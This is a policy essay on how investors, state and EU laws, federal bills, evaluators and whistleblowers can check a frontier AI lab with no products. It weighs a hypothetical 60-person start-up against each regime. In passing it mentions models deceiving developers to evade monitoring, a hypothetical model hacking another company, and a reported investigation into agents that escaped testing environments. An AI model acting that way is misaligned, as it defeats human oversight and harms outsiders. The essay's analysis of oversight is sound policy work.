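SSI's backers include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Nvidia, and several of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms. If Nvidia's access to the research was "rare", most of the others have presumably seen less. SSI has not said whether any backer has a vote on its board. Sutskever said he refused Meta's offer, so he evidently has a good deal of control, though his investors may have agreed with him.

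Unlike investors in an ordinary start-up, SSI's backers have no sales to follow, so they must judge from demonstrations, conversations and staff departures whether its research is failing. Even a sensible investor might keep funding it for a long time. Suppose an investor thinks a lab's approach has a 4% chance of working, and that the lab will be worth $1 trillion if it does. An approach that works has a 30% chance each year of producing a convincing result, and one that doesn't work never produces one.

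After three years without a result, the investor's estimate should fall from 4% to

(0.04 × 0.7³) / (0.04 × 0.7³ + 0.96) = 1.4%.

The attempt is still worth about $14 billion on average, so continuing is a good bet if it takes another $5 billion. Its value falls below $5 billion only after six years without a result. This investor does not have a soft budget constraint in the usual sense, because they would be willing to stop if the attempt were worth less than the money needed to continue, but the prize is so large that this rarely happens.

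The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. Investors in SSI can lose no more than their investment, even if the lab's AI causes a catastrophe. Like a reactor owner whose liability is limited by law, they have much less reason to prevent a disaster than a failed project. News that the research works but is dangerous might even increase the value of their shares.

Sutskever's way of doing research could make a failing bet harder to recognise. He told Patel that a "top-down belief" about how AI ought to work sustains him when experiments contradict him, since a bug can make an experiment fail even when the idea is right. Many good scientists work this way, and Sutskever's record suggests his intuitions deserve some trust. But his backers would find it hard to tell justified persistence from stubbornness, and unlike Kelly Johnson with Suntan, he has no other project to turn to.

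### Runway and hiring

SSI can be patient only as long as its money lasts. If it had $7 billion to spend over five years, the short end of Sutskever's 5-to-20-year forecast, it could spend $1.4 billion a year, about a quarter of what OpenAI was reportedly spending on experiments in 2025. Over 20 years, it could spend only $350 million a year. SSI has already used some of the money and now plans to run ten times as much computing power. Unless it succeeds early, it will almost certainly have to raise more.

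Investors may then be less willing to fund SSI. OpenAI had secured only $11 billion of a planned $30 billion by the end of October 2026, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Wanted $30BN. It Got $11BN* (2026). It struggled even though it had more than a billion weekly users and could show investors its sales. SSI would have only its research to show, and would have to let more people see it or ask them to trust the judgment of those who had.

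Globes reported in August that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The report gave no source, so it should carry little weight. If it is true, SSI came under pressure to develop a product within about two years of its founding, before it had any customers.

Competition for staff adds to the pressure. Daniel Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta in 2025. Patel suggested that a founder would be unlikely to leave if the company were making great breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Gross had in effect accepted Meta's offer when SSI refused it, that this had given Gross "a lot of near-term liquidity", and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. Thinking Machines lost three co-founders within its first year, one to Meta and two to OpenAI.

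A lab of about 50 people can't easily lose many of them, and each departure removes someone who might have noticed a mistake or objected to a dangerous experiment. SSI can offer its researchers freedom and time, which may attract people who care more about safety than money. But if part of their pay is in shares, they also have a financial reason to want results that impress the next investors.

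## Which outside checks reach a lab that sells nothing

Safe Superintelligence has published almost nothing about its safety work, and few laws would require it to publish more. Legislators in California, New York and Brussels aimed their rules for powerful AI mainly at companies that release it.

A hypothetical start-up in San Francisco has 60 employees, $4 billion from investors and no revenue. It has trained a very large model that only its own staff use, mostly to write code and run experiments.

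### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law applies to any "frontier developer" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that much training takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, which the start-up could easily afford.

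Only some of the law's duties apply once a developer passes the compute threshold. Others apply when a developer deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available to outsiders for more than development or testing. The rest apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty under SB 53 | What triggers it | Does the start-up have it? |
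|---|---|---|
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Compute | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | Compute | Yes |
| Let staff who manage these risks warn the authorities | Compute | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Deployment | No |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Revenue | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Revenue | No |
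| Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally | Revenue | No |

The start-up is exempt from the duties that matter most for a lab that uses its model only internally, because they apply only to large developers. A large developer must explain publicly how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

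The duty to report incidents is also narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion of damage, and cases where someone is hurt because a model escaped control or its weights were stolen. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If the start-up's model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the start-up might not have to report it.

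The start-up would face no fine under SB 53 for illegally hiding an incident, because the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. The protections for staff have more force, because an employee could sue if the start-up punished them for giving a warning. If the employee showed that the warning contributed to the punishment, the start-up would have to prove that it would have punished them even without the warning.

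A developer's revenue also includes the revenue of any company that controls it or shares its owner. Alphabet's revenue would make Google DeepMind a large developer even if the lab sold nothing. A minority investor's revenue would not normally count. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that earned its first $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

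Legislators wrote that they wanted to alert the public to serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is a practical measure of size because a developer knows last year's figure before it starts training, and accountants can check it. But a lab can be rich without selling anything. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that "large" describes "well-resourced" developers. A start-up with $4 billion is well resourced, so the department could propose counting capital or spending on computing and stay within the law's purpose.

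SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A lab whose only customer is the Pentagon might escape some of the law's duties. The weapons plants regulated themselves for four decades, which is a reason to be wary of this exception.

### How New York dropped the test that would have worked

New York's original RAISE Act could have covered the start-up. According to JD Supra, the act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. It exempted universities doing academic research.

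Governor Kathy Hochul approved the law in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies now have one definition in both states, but the start-up no longer counts as large in either.

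New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and lawyers describe its scope differently. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, which would include a model that a Manhattan lab used only internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says it applies only to developers that make their models available in the state, which would exclude such a lab.

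### When internal use counts in Europe

The EU's AI Act does not use revenue to decide which models it covers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with no sales could still be fined up to €15 million.

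These duties depend on "placing on the market", which means supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free app can therefore bring a model under the Act. The start-up has not supplied its model to anyone. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and models built and used solely for scientific research.

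Internal use is harder to classify. Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market if the company that made it builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service in the EU. The preamble excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble can guide judges but cannot create a duty by itself, so a court might have to decide how that addition applies to a lab that sells nothing.

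The Act would almost certainly not apply if the model were used only by staff in California for research, but it probably would if the start-up opened a Paris office and used the model to screen job applicants. A company that kept its best model hidden but used it to build products it sold in Europe would fall between these two cases, because regulators could argue that the hidden model was essential to those products.

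### Washington's power over releases

Congress has not yet passed a law of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compared three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it would not affect a model nobody planned to release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act could do more if its evaluators examined models during development. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, September 2026) relayed a report that the bill would embed outside evaluators in labs' development work. However, the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the evaluators might have no fixed rule to enforce.

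The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would reach furthest into a lab with no products. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Neither measure depends on a lab selling anything, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The effect of any of the three on the start-up would also depend on whether Congress defined a developer by its computing power, its models' abilities or its revenue.

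The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which were "covered frontier models". Because the test would measure ability regardless of revenue, it could cover the start-up's model. But the order ruled out mandatory licensing, which Just Security argued the administration could not lawfully have created without authority from Congress.

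The administration then decided not to publish the framework it developed under the order. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a description of it as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

The government has nevertheless had considerable power over companies that wanted to launch a model. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this power amounts to licensing. It reports that in June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it received approval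 for a broad launch in July. The start-up has no launch to delay, but export controls might still affect it, because American law can treat giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology as an export.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", a term that here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of which would be useful in a lab that releases nothing. Safe Superintelligence did not sign it.

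Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the accord has no penalties or timetable. The new force, which is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, had no budget or legal authority of its own. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the force would also have to reconcile a deeply divided Cabinet.

Stan reported that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. A regulator can evidently act on a model that no customer was using, at least once the model has affected outsiders. But this investigation followed public disclosures by the companies and by Hugging Face. If a lab that sells nothing kept a similar escape quiet and the victim could not trace it, the commission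 might never learn of it.

### What customers, courts and shareholders would find out

The start-up's only users are its 60 employees, who use the model for the same few tasks and would miss many faults that the public would find. It also has no contracts with customers. A bank that buys an AI service will often ask how the supplier protects its systems, require prompt notice of a breach and reserve a right to audit. The bank wants these terms to protect itself, but they also give an outsider a reason and a right to question the supplier. The start-up's cloud provider or chip supplier might impose its own terms, though mostly to make sure it gets paid.

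Courts would also be a weaker check on the start-up. American product liability law often lets people injured by a defective product recover damages without proving that the seller was careless. Because the start-up sells nothing, a stranger whose computers were damaged by its model would probably have to prove negligence. A lawsuit could force the start-up to hand over its records, but the victim would first have to find out whose model had done the damage. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 does not make developers liable for downstream harm, so that law would not help much. The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft would fill part of this gap.

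Selling shares to the public exposes a company to another kind of scrutiny. In the filing for its 2026 listing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic added that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI that accelerates progress. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

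These disclosures concern internal work that no customer would have seen. Anthropic had to tell investors about it because it affects the value of the company's shares, but regulators, rivals and critics could also read the filing. The start-up can raise billions from a few wealthy investors without publishing anything similar. It is not allowed to lie to those investors, but they are free to keep what they learn to themselves. Even a public filing is a limited check on safety, because a danger that falls entirely on strangers may not affect the share price much.

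### What evaluators can see, and what they can publish

METR used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the difference. It also found that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration.

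This is stronger evidence than a company's account of itself, because METR could look at the data and was willing to contradict its host. Anthropic's amended filing came five days later. METR's findings may have prompted it, although the company could already have been preparing the disclosure.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers know METR's conclusion but cannot examine most of the strongest evidence for it. Cotra argued in September that outside scientists should be able to judge an evaluator's published evidence for themselves, partly so that they could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She also observed that AI companies learn about one another's safety methods mostly from public documents. But rivals can copy better ways of using AI agents for research as well as better ways of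 monitoring them. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, though the redactions also protect the company's lead.

The start-up could invite METR in as easily as Anthropic did, and SB 53 would not penalise it, since sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. But it has no customers to reassure, and no law requires it to invite METR. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a requirement to fix the faults they find.

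Access matters more for internal models because developers may guard them less carefully. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside labs had not necessarily been through much safety testing and sometimes ran without important safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) also reports Chan's concern that the tests companies publish may not represent how they use their models. Chan was speaking about companies with products. A lab without products has even less reason to build these safeguards, because it will not need them for a public version.

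### Staff warnings in a lab of 60 people

With so few other sources of information, outsiders would depend heavily on the start-up's employees. Whatever the lab's revenue, SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking but may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

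Small labs also have fewer people who might speak up. Suppose that each year one employee in 500 is alarmed and brave enough to contact the authorities. The authorities could then expect ten reports a year from a company with 5,000 staff, but would have only about an 11% chance of receiving even one from the start-up. Its staff would also find it hard to stay anonymous, since a report that described a particular experiment might narrow the source to three or four people.

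SB 53's new protections do not cover warnings to the press. Journalists learned of the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic about unreleased models, but those companies have thousands of current and former employees. Reporters can also test their public products, read court papers and interview their customers. At a lab like the start-up, reporters would depend on a few dozen people with confidentiality agreements, or on investors who want the company to look successful.

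### Reasons to leave such a lab alone

One defence of the revenue threshold is that a lab without sales probably poses less risk, since criminals cannot rent a model that nobody sells and a small lab may be well behind the leaders. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations may by now be much less capable than the best, so a rule based on compute alone would burden some labs that are not very dangerous. This is a good reason to exempt labs with weak models, but not a lab whose model is as capable as OpenAI's, because theft, misuse by staff and loss of control do not depend on how much the lab earns. California's legislators accepted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might become dangerous enough to need another law.

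Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help someone reproduce it. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Summaries of internal risks go to the state confidentially and are exempt from its public records law. The risk of spreading dangerous knowledge is therefore a reason not to make the start-up publish everything, but a much weaker reason not to make it report to officials.

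Secrecy has a more direct benefit for security. Attackers have less to probe when a model has no public service, and rivals cannot train their own models on its answers. Every evaluator with an employee's access is another person who could be bribed or have their password stolen. But a small lab may have poor security without knowing it, and an outside inspection might reveal this before an attacker does.

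### Checks that do not depend on revenue

New York could return to its original test of $100 million spent on computing, and California could adopt it. Either change would cover well-funded neolabs without affecting most small companies. But two labs could train identical models and only one would cross the threshold, because one paid full price for chips and the other got a discount from a supplier that had invested in it. A threshold based on the number of operations avoids that problem but goes out of date as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below California's threshold.

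Testing what a model can do would be more accurate, but it requires access to the model first. If the threshold is secret, developers can't tell whether to expect a review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggested keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simpler measure of compute or capability, which officials would have to update often. Officials could also abuse the power to stop a model, and the Center for American Progress wanted Congress to add mandatory disclosure and court review.

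California could instead extend its internal-use reporting requirement to every frontier developer. If preparing the summaries took one full-time employee, that would be 1.7% of the start-up's staff, compared with 0.02% at a company of 5,000. The burden would be heavier for the start-up but manageable. The state would need people who could understand the reports, and it would have to protect them because they would be a target for spies. It would also need to let the attorney general fine smaller developers, though the current maximum fine of $1 million would be only 0.025% of the start-up's $4 billion.

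Investors could act without waiting for a new law, for example by holding back half of a $1 billion investment until evaluators they trusted had examined the lab's models and security. But a sought-after founder could take money from someone less demanding, and investors could waive the condition once they were eager for results. They might also keep an alarming finding quiet to protect the value of their shares. Letting the evaluators report serious dangers directly to a regulator would reduce that problem, but it would also lead some founders to refuse the money.

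Chip suppliers would be harder to avoid. Nvidia supplies Safe Superintelligence, owns part of it and has signed the White House accord. It could therefore ask labs that buy enough chips for a very large training run to accept outside audits. But this would give Nvidia power over firms it invests in and their competitors, while it also earns more by selling them more chips. A government could limit that power by writing the conditions itself and requiring suppliers to report large orders. Officials would then know which labs to inspect, including those with nothing to sell, but they would still need a legal right to enter.
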